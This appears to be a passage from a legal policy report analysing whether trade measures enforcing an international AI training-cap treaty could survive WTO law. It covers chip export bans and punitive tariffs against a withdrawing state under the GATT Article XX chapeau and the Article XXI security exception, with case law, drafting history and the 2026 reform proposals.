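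The text of Article XX also leaves room for measures that press another member to change its policies. The *U.S. Closing Statement at the Second Panel Meeting* (2020), which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) filed in the China case, argued that a measure aimed at another member's policies can qualify if addressing those policies is necessary to an Article XX objective. In the soft drinks dispute, USTR had earlier told the Appellate Body that Article XX(d) did not cover measures to press another member to keep a treaty. The two positions are compatible because (d) requires a law for the measure to enforce, while (a) and (b) specify only what the measure must protect, not how.

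The best case for the tariff builds on this. Once the leaving state has enough chips, no border measure can stop a training run inside its territory. Only its own government can, so changing that government's decision may be the only peaceful way left to protect life. The tariff need not be certain to succeed. Even in *Mexico – Soft Drinks*, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that a measure's results must be predictable for the measure to count as designed to secure compliance. The tariff might also be effective largely without being collected. If Nordhaus's climate model also applies to AI, the threat alone could keep states in the agreement, and every state that stayed would keep its limits on dangerous training.

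A uniform tariff would avoid one weakness of the American defence. The United States struggled to explain why it had taxed some products and exempted others. A duty on all goods from the leaving state doesn't select among products, and its breadth makes sense if the purpose is to make leaving expensive. But it would restrict trade much more, and the European Union had already objected that the American duties applied to products regardless of any moral taint.

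The argument also has no obvious limit. China warned the 2020 panel that, on the American view, a member could raise duties on any product to any level for as long as it liked. Members of an AI agreement would need to show why a 25% duty was necessary when a 10% duty, or one on the technology sector alone, might have been enough. They would also need evidence that the leaving state was likely to respond. The United States pointed out that China had begun negotiations after the tariffs, but it also told the panel that China was continuing the practices the tariffs targeted. A simulation of how states behave in general would be weak evidence of how a particular government would respond, especially one that had known about the tariff and left anyway.

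Members could not fill this gap by relying on the chip export ban. *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* allows a government to defend measures as parts of one policy, but under the 2020 panel's reasoning each part must itself contribute. If the chip ban already kept the leaving state from building a dangerous system, the tariff would add little. The tariff would be easier to defend if the chip ban were failing and the leaving state depended heavily on exports to the members. Even then, a panel that followed the 2020 report would probably reject it without specific evidence that the pressure was working.

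## Whether treaty membership is a lawful ground for discrimination

A government that shows its measure is necessary to protect life must still satisfy the chapeau's rules against unjustifiable discrimination and disguised trade restrictions. The trade-law scholar Lorand Bartels notes that these conditions have decided a number of disputes. They pose a problem for an AI agreement that bans chip sales to outsiders, because the ban applies to any state that has not joined, even though the danger depends on what is happening in that state's data centres.

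### The chapeau's three tests

In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body divided the chapeau of Article XX into three standards: no arbitrary discrimination, no unjustifiable discrimination and no disguised restriction on international trade. The first two apply only "between countries where the same conditions prevail". A panel may compare two exporting countries, or an exporting country with the one that imposed the measure. It examines how the defending government applies the measure, both in its detailed rules and in daily practice. The government cannot rely again on the importance of its aim, which it has already had to prove under one of Article XX's paragraphs.

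The first American draft of Article XX, in 1946, contained no such conditions. Britain proposed them that November to prevent abuse of the exceptions. The Appellate Body therefore treats the chapeau as an expression of the principle of good faith. A government may use an exception, but it must do so reasonably and without making other members' rights worthless. The Appellate Body described its task as finding a "line of equilibrium" between the two, and said that the line's position depends on the facts of each case. This gives panels wide discretion, and none has yet ruled on a trade ban that enforces a safety treaty against a state that left it.

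The test for disguised restrictions is mainly about protectionism. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*, the panel counted it in Brazil's favour that the country banned used tyres as well as retreaded ones, which in principle deprived Brazil's own retreaders of foreign casings. The chip export ban should do well on this test because it reduces the sales of the members' own chipmakers. The AI import ban and the punitive tariff shelter domestic firms from competition, so the leaving state would search the public record for signs that those firms had lobbied for these measures.

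### Legal status or conduct

GATT does not define "conditions". Members of an AI agreement would argue that a state's obligations are among them, because a state that has promised to obey a cap on training is in a different position from one that is free to exceed it, even if both are under the cap this year. The leaving state would reply that the relevant conditions are facts about the danger, such as what its laboratories are training and who can check.

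The Appellate Body held in *EC – Seal Products* (2014) that the relevant conditions are those relating to the policy objective that justifies the measure, and that the type of breach may also help to show which countries a panel should compare. A government that says conditions differ between two countries has to prove it. For a measure defended under Article XX(b), then, a condition is relevant if it affects the risk to life. A binding promise may affect that risk if it makes dangerous training less likely. Membership can therefore count under this test, but only as evidence about risk, which the members have to supply.

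Another reason to doubt that legal status is enough by itself is that, if it were, any group of states could sign a treaty and then claim that conditions were different in states that had not signed. The most-favoured-nation rule would protect a state only until its trading partners agreed to exclude it. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body said that the drafters included the chapeau in Article XX to stop members from making their GATT obligations optional.

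### The shrimp dispute

*US – Shrimp* concerned Section 609, a 1989 American law that banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm sea turtles. Turtles drown in trawl nets unless the net has a turtle excluder device, a kind of trapdoor that lets them escape. American trawlers already had to use the devices at home. The United States certified countries whose rules matched its own or where shrimp fishing posed no threat to turtles, and refused most wild shrimp from the rest. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the law was a genuine conservation measure under Article XX(g), but found that the United States had applied it in a way that breached the chapeau.

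The statute called for a foreign programme "comparable" to the American one, but officials checked only whether a country required the devices and ignored its other efforts to protect turtles. The Appellate Body held that a government may not use an embargo to make others adopt essentially the same programme as its own without considering how conditions differ in their territories. The United States had even refused shrimp that foreign boats had caught using the approved devices in the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles and suspected that the United States cared more about getting other governments to copy its rules.

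The United States had also negotiated unevenly. It concluded a convention on sea turtles with five countries in the Americas, but proposed no agreement to the four complainants until after the ban had taken effect against them in May 1996. Fourteen countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to introduce the devices, and received much more help with the technology. All other countries had four months, including India, which said it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States said the deadlines differed because the technology had improved in the meantime. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because governments still had to pass the new rules and enforce them on large fleets. It acknowledged that the short deadline resulted from an American court's decisions, but held that a state is responsible for the acts of its courts.

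The certification process was just as weak. Applicant governments had no formal chance to answer the case against them. Those denied certification received no reasons and could not appeal. They could learn of the denial only by seeing that their names were missing from a published list.

The United States kept Section 609 and in 1999 rewrote the guidelines for applying it. A country could now qualify without the devices if its own programme was comparably effective. A country that seemed likely to fail would receive a preliminary notice that gave reasons, suggested remedies and invited further information. The United States had also begun to admit shrimp caught with the devices in the waters of uncertified countries. Malaysia challenged the revised rules too, and lost in 2001. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may make access to its market depend on the exporting country having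 a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, because this leaves that country free to choose one suited to its conditions.

Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before it could impose a ban. The Appellate Body disagreed, because that would have given every country in the negotiations a veto over the American measure. The United States had to make an effort with the Asian countries comparable, in resources and energy, to the one it had made in the Americas. It had already circulated possible elements of a regional convention, taken part in meetings at Sabah and Perth, and supported a round of talks at Kuantan that produced a memorandum of understanding. The Appellate Body upheld the measure for as long as such efforts continued.

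Members of an AI agreement would start in a stronger position than the United States did in 1996, because they would already have negotiated with the leaving state and reached an agreement that it once accepted. But under the 2001 ruling, the duty to negotiate continues. Members would lose much of their advantage if they refused to talk after the withdrawal, or if they drafted new terms among themselves and presented them as the condition for return.

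The 1999 guidelines also gave treaty membership a limited role. American officials had to consider a country's participation in any international agreement to protect turtles, along with its protection of nesting beaches and its enforcement of its own laws. Joining an agreement could help a country's application but was not required. The Appellate Body cited this provision as one reason the guidelines were flexible.

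### When the reason for discriminating does not fit the aim

Treaty membership was the ground for discrimination in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*. Brazil's import ban exempted remoulded tyres, a kind of retread, from its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, because Uruguay had successfully challenged the ban before a MERCOSUR tribunal. The panel found no unjustifiable discrimination because few tyres had entered under the exemption. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding, holding that the analysis should focus on the reason for the discrimination. Discrimination is arbitrary or unjustifiable, it held, if the reason has no rational connection to the measure's aim or goes against it.

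Brazil acted rationally in obeying the MERCOSUR tribunal, but the tribunal's ruling had nothing to do with the health risks of waste tyres, and the exemption let in more of the tyres that Brazil called dangerous. The Appellate Body added that Brazil could have raised a health defence before the tribunal but chose not to. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *AB in Tyres and the Chapeau Jurisprudence* (2007) pointed out that the Appellate Body had clarified for the first time that a measure's objective belongs in the analysis under the chapeau.

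Members of an AI agreement could make an argument that Brazil could not. Their agreement would exist to reduce the danger they cite, whereas MERCOSUR does not exist to deal with waste tyres, so a preference for members is not inherently irrational. Under the ruling, however, a government could not justify cutting off the leaving state simply by saying that the agreement required it. The government would also have to explain why that requirement makes anyone safer.

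In *EC – Seal Products*, the European Union exempted Inuit hunts from its ban on seal products, though they can also be cruel. According to *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary published by the American Society of International Law, the Appellate Body objected that the European Union had not tried to improve animal welfare in those hunts. The exception's vague wording could also let in products from hunts that were really commercial, and the European Union could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use it. Supporting Inuit communities is a respectable aim, but it was not the aim that justified the ban. An AI agreement would have a similar problem if it let a close ally or a poorer member exceed the limits for reasons unrelated to safety.

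The most recent cases concern palm oil. Growing crops for fuel can push food production onto new land, which can lead to forests being cleared elsewhere. This effect is called indirect land-use change. The European Union classified palm oil as high-risk for it, and limited and then phased out the palm-based fuel that could count towards its renewable energy targets. Producers could avoid the limit by having their fuel certified as low-risk. In March 2024, a WTO panel hearing Malaysia's complaint found the policy justified under paragraphs (b) and (g) of Article XX, but the policy failed under the chapeau because the European Union had not reviewed its data on time and the certification scheme was defective. A related French tax measure also failed, partly because the European Union did not show that palm-based fuel could qualify as low-risk under it. One panelist wrote separately that the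 discrimination was more fundamental and that the limit was also a disguised restriction on trade.

Indonesia's complaint produced a similar result in January 2025. Agence Europe's *WTO partially upholds EU's 'RED II' dispute with Jakarta* calls the two disputes almost identical. The Jakarta Post's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025) reports that the panel found deficiencies in how the EU prepared, published and administered its measures. The EU (2025) took the ruling as confirmation that its legal framework was compatible with WTO rules, provided it made certain changes.

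The palm oil rulings help an AI agreement in one respect, because they allow a government to treat a foreign product worse on account of a global danger that is hard to measure. They also show that a sound policy can fail because of how it is administered. For example, members might classify the leaving state as high-risk in 2028 because its laboratories were building very large data centres, and still rely on that assessment in 2031, after most of the data centres had closed. Even if the original decision was right, the ban would by then have the same defect as the European Union's palm oil measures.

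### Two hard cases

A state might leave the agreement because of a dispute over voting rights but have the agreement's cap on computing power in its own law. Its laboratories might obey that law, and the agreement's inspectors might have the same access as before. A membership-based ban would still stop that state from buying AI chips. The same ban would let a member keep buying them even if its largest laboratory had exceeded the cap and its government had turned inspectors away.

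The second case could arise under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a member that violates the treaty does not automatically lose access to chips. The table compares a ban based on membership with one based on conduct.

| State | Ban based on membership | Ban based on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Member that keeps to the limits | Can buy chips | Can buy chips |
| Member that breaches the limits | Can buy chips until the other members act | Cannot buy chips |
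| Leaving state that keeps to the limits and admits inspectors | Cannot buy chips | Can buy chips |
| Leaving state that breaches the limits or refuses inspectors | Cannot buy chips | Cannot buy chips |

A state that leaves the agreement but still complies with its rules has a strong claim under *US – Shrimp*. Its position is close to that of the boats in that case, which used the approved devices but could not sell their catch in the United States because they fished in the waters of a country it had not certified. The leaving state is in the same condition as a compliant member with respect to the danger the ban is meant to reduce, and differs only in legal status.

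Members might argue that excluding a state that has left the agreement but behaves safely still protects life indirectly, because the threat of exclusion discourages states from leaving and an agreement with more members is safer. This reason is rationally connected to the aim, so *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* does not rule it out. But a ban based on conduct would also deter the departures that matter most, since a state that left to build a forbidden system would lose its supply of chips under either ban. The membership-based ban adds a penalty only for states that leave and then behave safely, and members would struggle to explain what danger that extra penalty prevents.

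Members' best explanation is probably enforcement. An agreement needs states that will pay for inspectors and refuse to sell chips to dangerous customers, and it might not have enough of them if too many compliant states preferred to stay outside. The leaving state could also resell the chips it bought. These concerns are real, but members could address them directly by charging outsiders for inspections and requiring them to adopt the same resale controls.

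If a member breaches the agreement but keeps its privileges, any state that the ban excludes can use this to challenge the ban, even a state that is dangerous. A state that had left the agreement and was openly training a forbidden system could tell the panel that a member was doing the same and still receiving chips. The panel would then be comparing two countries with similar conditions but different treatment, and the favourable treatment would work against the aim of the ban. In the tyres case, the Appellate Body objected to an exemption that went against the aim "to however small a degree", so members could not safely reply that only one of them was cheating.

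Treaty members could defend a delay before cutting off trade with a member in breach. That member may be more likely to return to the limits if the others investigate and negotiate first, which would be a reason connected to safety. The panel would want to see a real procedure with deadlines. It would also ask whether the leaving state had the same time to correct a breach, because giving some countries three years and others four months had counted against the United States.

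### What membership adds to a promise

Members have a stronger reply about the state that leaves but still complies. Membership brings inspections, regular reports and a binding commitment, whereas an outsider's compliance this year is weak evidence that it will comply next year. Chips last for years, and the seller cannot easily get them back if the buyer changes its mind. On this argument, the two states in the example are not in the same condition, because the one that left has only promised to comply, without accepting verification.

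This can be tested by asking which parts of membership reduce the risk, and whether a state can accept those parts without joining. Under a separate agreement, a state can open its data centres to inspectors, file the same reports as members, and make a binding promise with the same notice period that members must give before withdrawing. Members can leave too, so their commitments also last only as long as that notice period. If the outsider broke its promise, it would lose its supply of chips, as a member should. It would still lack a vote, a share in the budget and perhaps access to secret information about how inspectors detect cheating, but lacking these would not make it much more likely to exceed the cap.

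So the reply justifies a demand for verification but, in most circumstances, not a demand for membership. It is much stronger against a state that offers inspections only on its own terms. If the leaving state chose which sites inspectors could visit, or could expel them overnight, members could show a difference that bears directly on the danger. They could then refuse to sell it chips without having to prove that it had exceeded any limit. Its earlier withdrawal might also justify closer inspection than a long-standing member receives, at least for some years.

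The reply would be weak if members did not meet the same standard themselves. If the two largest powers in the agreement inspected their own laboratories and only reported the results, they could hardly tell a panel that no state can be trusted without outside inspectors. It would not help if the agreement's charter allowed its inspectors to visit only member states, because the members would have written that restriction, and a panel that followed the tyres ruling would ask how the restriction itself served safety.

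### Drafting a clause that could survive

These rulings suggest a clause roughly to the effect that members must refuse AI chips to any state, party or not, that exceeds the training cap or refuses the inspections that parties accept. The criteria concern conduct and verification, so withdrawing from the agreement would not by itself change a state's access to chips. Reselling chips to a state under the ban could be another criterion, since it adds to the same danger.

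The clause would also need an equivalence procedure, through which an outsider could show that a different system achieves the same result. For example, the leaving state might limit the size of data centres instead of the size of training runs. Under the 2001 shrimp ruling, members could insist that its system be as effective as theirs, but not that it be essentially the same. They would not have to write special terms for every country in advance. The procedure would have to work in practice, unlike the European Union's certificates for palm oil. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a model, since it exempts non-parties that comply with its controls.

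Before a ban took effect, the state concerned should receive the evidence against it, a chance to respond and enough time to correct the problem. The final decision should be in writing and give reasons, and a separate body should hear any appeal. Some of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which may not want to reveal how they obtained it. Members could disclose a summary instead, or let an independent reviewer see the full file. They should also set a date for reviewing each ban, so that it does not continue after the facts that justified it have changed. In an emergency, they could impose the ban first and hold the hearing soon afterwards, provided they would do the same to a member.

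Equal treatment of members in breach would be the hardest part to negotiate. A powerful state may sign an agreement partly because membership guarantees its supply of chips, and this clause would remove the guarantee. If suspending a member's supply required a vote of the Executive Council, the member's allies could block it, and the old discrimination would return in practice despite the neutral text. A safer rule would suspend sales automatically once inspectors reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to restore them for a stated safety reason.

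The existing proposals differ in how much redrafting they would need. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement makes chip sales depend on whether an agency has found a state compliant with its safeguards. It would need to make clear that non-members can apply for that finding and that members can lose it. Trager and colleagues also base certification on conduct, but they would deny a certificate to a state that regulated its own AI perfectly if it imported goods from uncertified states. Members would have to show how those imports added to the danger, or the requirement would look like an attempt to make others copy their trade policy. Certifying whole states would also exclude products that meet the standard, as happened to shrimp caught with approved devices, unless members admitted such products individually.

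The punitive tariff would change the most. Members could charge the 25% duty only on goods from states that exceeded the cap or refused inspection, which would end the discrimination against non-members that comply. But the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club is meant to make staying outside expensive, and a state that could avoid the duty by complying would have less reason to join. It would still have a reason to comply, and that is the incentive members would have to justify if they defended the tariff as a measure to protect life.

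## Who decides what a state's security requires

Article XXI of GATT, the security exception, has no chapeau, so a government that can rely on it may single out one country without having to show that it treats countries in the same position alike. If the exception covered the chip export ban, members of an AI agreement could refuse chips to the leaving state simply because it had left. The United States holds that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. Many other WTO members think a panel can review at least part of that decision.

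### The text of Article XXI

*The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade* introduces the exception with the words "Nothing in this Agreement", so it can excuse a breach of any GATT rule. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) protects "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", followed by three subparagraphs:

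- (i) relating to fissionable materials, such as uranium, or the materials they come from;
- (ii) relating to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- (iii) taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations.

Paragraph (c) protects action a member takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. It would cover the three example measures only if the Security Council ordered states to cut trade with the leaving state, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto such an order. States enforcing an AI agreement would therefore rely mainly on paragraph (b). The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain very similar exceptions, so the same dispute arises over cutting off cloud access.

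### Three readings of "which it considers"

On the first reading, paragraph (b) is fully self-judging. The government decides whether its action is necessary and whether one of the subparagraphs applies. A panel hearing a complaint about the chip export ban could only record that the government had invoked the exception.

A middle reading makes the clause self-judging only on necessity. The government would decide whether it needed the ban, but the panel would decide whether, for example, there was an emergency in international relations when the ban took effect. If the clause were fully reviewable, the panel would decide both questions, and members would have to prove necessity much as they do under Article XX.

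The wording of Article XXI(b) is hard to reconcile with full review by a panel. Article XX(b) covers measures "necessary" to protect life, while Article XXI(b) covers action that the member "considers necessary". A panel that made its own finding on necessity would be ignoring the word "considers". It is harder to say whether "considers" also governs the three subparagraphs of Article XXI(b).

The United States reads everything after "which" as a single description of the action, all of it for the government to judge. The other side reads each subparagraph as a separate limit. Suppose a lease allows a tenant to make "any repair which she considers necessary for her safety, relating to the roof or the wiring". On the second reading, the tenant decides whether a roof repair is necessary for her safety, but the clause does not let her install a new kitchen, even if she considers it a roof repair.

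Subparagraph (iii) best supports reading the subparagraphs as separate limits, because "taken in time of war" can describe actions but not interests. The words "relating to" in (i) and (ii) could describe either the action or the security interests. If they describe the interests, a government that may define its own interests has a stronger claim to decide whether (i) and (ii) are met. But in the Spanish text of GATT, which is equally authoritative, the word for "relating" is *relativas*, which is feminine and agrees with *medidas* (measures), not with the masculine *intereses* (interests). Even if the subparagraphs describe the action, the United States can still argue that the government judges whether its action fits the description.

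A better argument for the middle reading is that the subparagraphs would have almost no effect if each state alone decided whether they applied. The drafters could have ended paragraph (b) after "essential security interests", as they ended paragraph (a). Instead they added a list that includes the materials from which fissionable materials are derived. The United States replies that the list still guides a government acting in good faith, but that is a modest purpose for such precise wording.

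Ikeda (2023) rejects the self-judging reading and interprets subparagraph (ii) phrase by phrase, as a panel would have to. Ikeda also applies the principle of good faith to the opening words of paragraph (b). On that approach, even where the clause leaves the judgment to the government, the government must genuinely believe that its action is necessary.

### The argument from sovereignty

The case for full self-judgment rests on sovereignty as well as grammar. USTR (2025) told WTO members that every country has a sovereign right to take the action necessary to protect its essential security. It argued that only the member itself can make the subjective judgments about which of its interests concern security, which of those are essential, and what it must do to protect them.

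This is a good reason to leave those three judgments to governments, but none of them concerns the subparagraphs. An outsider can establish whether a cargo contains uranium or whether two states are at war. An "emergency in international relations" is harder to establish, because governments disagree about how bad relations must be to qualify, and some of the evidence may be secret. But that difficulty does not show that the treaty leaves the question to one of the parties.

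Sovereign states can agree to let others judge their conduct, and WTO members did so in 1995 when they accepted compulsory dispute settlement for claims under GATT. They did not exempt Article XXI. The WTO's dispute settlement rules contain no statement that security issues are "not susceptible for review", a phrase from an American submission that Kho, McNamara and colleagues quote in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*.

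The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) adds that litigation over security is futile, since no member would withdraw a measure it considered essential. Governments may well behave that way, but this doesn't settle whether a panel has the authority to rule on such a measure. A state that wins may also gain something even if the measure stays in place.

The United States also pointed to many bilateral and regional trade agreements that, in its view, let governments decide what their security requires. Some are much more explicit than GATT. In the agreement that the United States and Peru signed in 2006, a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Because the footnote begins "For greater certainty", the United States can argue that it only confirms what the clause already meant. But the footnote also shows that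 negotiators could exclude review explicitly when they wanted to, and GATT contains no similar wording.

### What the drafters said in 1947

The security exception began as part of the planned charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO), which was never established. In the New York draft of early 1947, it was one of the general exceptions and was subject to the same chapeau. It covered measures "relating to the protection of the essential security interests of a Member" in time of war or other emergency.

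The Dutch delegate, Speekenbrink, complained that he had read this phrase many times and still could not find its real meaning. He feared "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". He pointed out that the Netherlands needed food after the war and might claim that security required it to protect its farmers. IELP Blog's *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) reproduces the exchange.

John Leddy answered for the United States, which had written the original draft. He said that an exception for any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun", and that the drafters had tried to limit it to really essential interests. The emergency they had in mind was the period before the United States entered the Second World War in 1941, when it already rigidly controlled its imports and exports. Leddy said the clause had to strike a balance, giving governments some latitude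 without letting them use security as a cover for "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

Both sides can quote Leddy. He said nobody could deny a member's right to determine for itself what its security interests were, which supports the American position. But he also called the reference to war and emergency a limitation, which supports the other side, because the reference would limit very little if each government decided when it applied. The meeting's chairman doubted that any wording would prevent abuse, and expected the atmosphere inside the new organisation to be the only effective guarantee against it.

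The text Leddy was defending did not yet contain the word "considers", as a companion post on the IELP Blog points out. The negotiators added it later in 1947, when they moved the security exception into its own article, where the chapeau no longer applied. According to an American document of September 1947, quoted in IELP Blog's *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018), the new wording made clear that members could apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine". The document links the change to the Senate Finance Committee. This is probably the best drafting evidence for full self-judgment, but it records how one delegation understood the text, and a treaty's meaning depends on what all the parties agreed.

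Another exchange in 1947 helps the United States. Australia asked whether a member could use the charter's complaints procedure against a security measure. The American delegate replied that nobody could claim that such a measure violated the charter, but that a member it harmed could still seek redress. Australia then dropped its reservation. However, the delegate assumed that the measure really fell within the exception, and did not say who decides that if the parties disagree.

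In *The Making of the GATT Security Exception*, Pinchis-Paulsen used archives to reconstruct how the American delegation arrived at its text. Defence officials wanted more freedom of action than the trade officials thought a workable charter could allow. Pinchis-Paulsen favours a "bifurcated" interpretation, which treats the two parts of the exception differently. This history weakens the American claim to have held one clear view for more than 70 years, a claim that IELP Blog's *The historical references in the U.S. First Submission* (2019) also disputes. The drafting record shows that governments were to judge their own security interests, but not that they agreed to remove the other limits from review.

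### Security disputes under GATT

The last premise is that governments behaved for decades as if the clause were self-judging. There were few disputes to learn from. Pinchis-Paulsen quotes an observation that in GATT's first ten years, which included the Berlin airlift, the Korean War and the closing of the Suez Canal, nobody invoked the exception for an emergency in international relations.

The first dispute concerned measures much like the chip export ban. In 1948 the United States began requiring licences for exports of strategic goods to Europe, and it refused many licences for exports to Czechoslovakia, where Communists had taken power that February. Czechoslovakia raised the matter with the US government in December and received no reply, according to the WTO's *Article XXI*, a database entry on the case. It then complained to the full GATT membership.

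In the 1949 debate, one delegate said that every country must be the judge in the last resort of its own security, but should be careful not to undermine GATT. The members rejected the complaint against the United States by 17 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. They voted on whether the United States had broken its obligations, a question that would not have been theirs to decide if the security exception were fully self-judging.

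Ghana went further in 1961, when it defended a boycott of Portuguese goods over Portugal's war in Angola. It argued that each member was the sole judge of its essential security interests, and that a potential danger could be enough. No panel examined the claim.

In 1975 Sweden introduced an import quota on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots, the kind of measure that had worried Speekenbrink. It argued that it had to keep enough domestic production to supply the country in a war, and it relied on the "spirit" of Article XXI. Other members doubted that this justified the quota and asked for more evidence. Sweden ended the restrictions on leather and plastic shoes in 1977, without a ruling. The other members' response suggests that they did not feel bound to accept a government's own account of what its security required. The case also shows how broadly Sweden's argument could apply,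 since an army needs almost everything an economy produces.

In April 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the European Community, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. The Community told the GATT Council that it was exercising inherent rights, which Article XXI merely reflected, and that it needed no approval. It said each member was, in the last resort, the judge of how it used those rights. Argentina objected and pressed for an interpretation of the article.

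The members responded with a decision on 30 November 1982, which IELP Blog's *Questions about the 1982 Decision and Article XXI of the GATT* describes as a set of basic procedural guidelines. Under it, governments should inform other members of their security measures as fully as possible, though Article XXI(a) lets them withhold information. Members affected by such measures keep their "full rights" under GATT. The decision did not state who judges whether the exception applies, but those rights would mean less without the right to a ruling on that question.

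The dispute over Nicaragua came closest to a test. The United States banned all trade with Nicaragua in May 1985, citing the policies of the left-wing Sandinista government, and invoked subparagraph (iii). Under GATT, a single member could block a panel, and the United States accepted this one only on condition that it not examine the validity of the invocation or the motives for it. The panel reported in 1986 that, because it could not examine those questions, it could not find the United States either in compliance with its obligations or in breach of them. It also asked how the members could prevent excessive use of the exception if each government alone interpreted it. The members never adopted the report.

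The United States can present the exclusion in the panel's instructions as proof that GATT panels did not review security claims. But the exclusion would have been unnecessary if the article already barred review. Since 1995, a defending government has not been able to insist on such an exclusion, because a panel is set up with a standard mandate unless every member, including the complainant, objects.

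The disputes show that governments were reluctant to judge one another's security measures, and that several claimed the right to decide for themselves what their security required. Under the law of treaties, later practice can fix the meaning of a text if it establishes that the parties agree on the interpretation. GATT practice does not establish such agreement. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* concludes that the American position also lacks support in the text, context, purpose or negotiating history of Article XXI.

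### The International Court of Justice and Nicaragua

Nicaragua also challenged American conduct, including the embargo, before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) under the two countries' 1956 friendship and commerce treaty. In its June 1986 judgment, the ICJ noted that the treaty's security exception covered measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, whereas GATT's covers those that a party "considers" necessary. The court therefore had the power to decide whether the American measures were necessary, and it found that the embargo was not.

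The comparison partly supports the American reading, because the ICJ clearly thought that "considers" made a difference. But the court was interpreting the 1956 treaty, and the difference it identified concerns necessity. It did not discuss who decides whether there is a war or an emergency under GATT. The judgment is therefore strong evidence against full review of Article XXI(b), but it is as consistent with the middle reading as with the American one. In April 2019 a WTO panel ruled directly on the question for the first time and held that panels can review the clause.

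### The American proposal of March 2026

The United States rejects that ruling and has asked the other members to overrule it. On 23 March 2026, three days before the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, it proposed an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in GATT and the agreements on services and intellectual property. Under the proposal, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the circumstances in the subparagraphs existed. If a member invoked the exception, the panel would only note this in its report.

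The Biden administration had proposed something similar in December 2024, but its proposal told affected members to claim compensation for lost trade benefits without alleging a breach, as IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) explains. The March 2026 text did not mention that remedy, and the post raises the question of whether the Trump administration still accepted it.

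The proposal would remove almost all the legal risk for an AI agreement's members. They could invoke Article XXI for the chip export ban, the AI import ban or even the punitive tariff, and no panel could review the claim. The leaving state could also avoid review if it stopped selling them minerals or components that their chip industry needed and called this essential to its security.

Adopting the interpretation would be difficult. The WTO's founding agreement requires the votes of three-quarters of the members (125 of 166), and in practice members look for consensus. The African Group has about 45 members, so it could block the proposal alone if they voted together, and it has good reason to. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu 2026), which compares the reform papers before the conference, reports that both China and the African Group object to growing abuse of the security exceptions and want multilateral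 rules to control it. The United Kingdom took neither side and called for a solution satisfactory to all members.

Developing countries have a particular objection to full self-judgment. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) argues that it would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy. A rich state could subsidise or protect its chip industry in the name of security, but a poorer state with the same legal right would have far less money to use it. Leddy's concern about commercial measures applies here too, and the industries at stake are larger than Swedish bootmaking.

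### China, the European Union and the reform talks

In its reform paper of February 2026, China warned that "abuse of security exceptions" and violations of the most-favoured-nation rule are eroding the trading system (quoted in Kanth 2026, *Trade*). In 2019 it proposed that members notify security measures more fully and that affected states have quicker remedies. The Geopolitics' *China Leans Towards Reforming WTO's National Security Exception* points out that China also screens foreign investment for security reasons, under rules that are far from transparent. A strict reading of Article XXI could therefore constrain China's own policies.

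The United States and China would lead the coalition in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so their disagreement over whether a panel can review a security defence could matter a good deal. If the leaving state challenged both of them over the chip controls, the United States would probably tell the panel that it could not review the defence. China could hardly say the same without giving up an argument it has used against American measures. It could instead defend the controls on the middle reading, but it would then have to prove that one of the subparagraphs applied.

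The European Union's position is harder to classify. Before the Yaoundé conference, the EU called for a trading system with both more flexibility for members' "security preferences" and effective dispute settlement, but it proposed no new wording for Article XXI. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that in July 2026 the EU suggested reviewing the existing exceptions to the most-favoured-nation rule to make sure they leave enough room for economic security. MLex's *EU renews calls for WTO reforms on rules, governance, state intervention* (2026) describes this as a question for members to examine. If the review led to a broader exception and panels still decided whether it applied, members of an AI agreement might find the chip export ban easier to justify, but they would have to produce evidence.

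The European Union (2026) told a WTO meeting in July that it had effectively suspended its trade concessions to Russia to protect its essential security interests, and it opposed Russia's request for a panel on the EU's carbon border charge. To defend its sanctions, the EU does not need to claim that it alone decides whether the security exception applies, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine counts as a war under any reading of subparagraph (iii).

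A European Parliament text from March 2026 cites Article XXI in support of the European Union's trade deal with the United States, while insisting that such measures remain exceptional and limited in time. IELP Blog's *European Parliament Cites GATT Article XXI as Justification for Trade Deal* (2026) calls this dangerous if the Parliament meant it as a legal defence. Governments usually invoke the exception to justify treating an adversary worse, but this defence would use it to justify treating an ally better. Members of an AI agreement who gave one another privileged access to chips could make the same argument.

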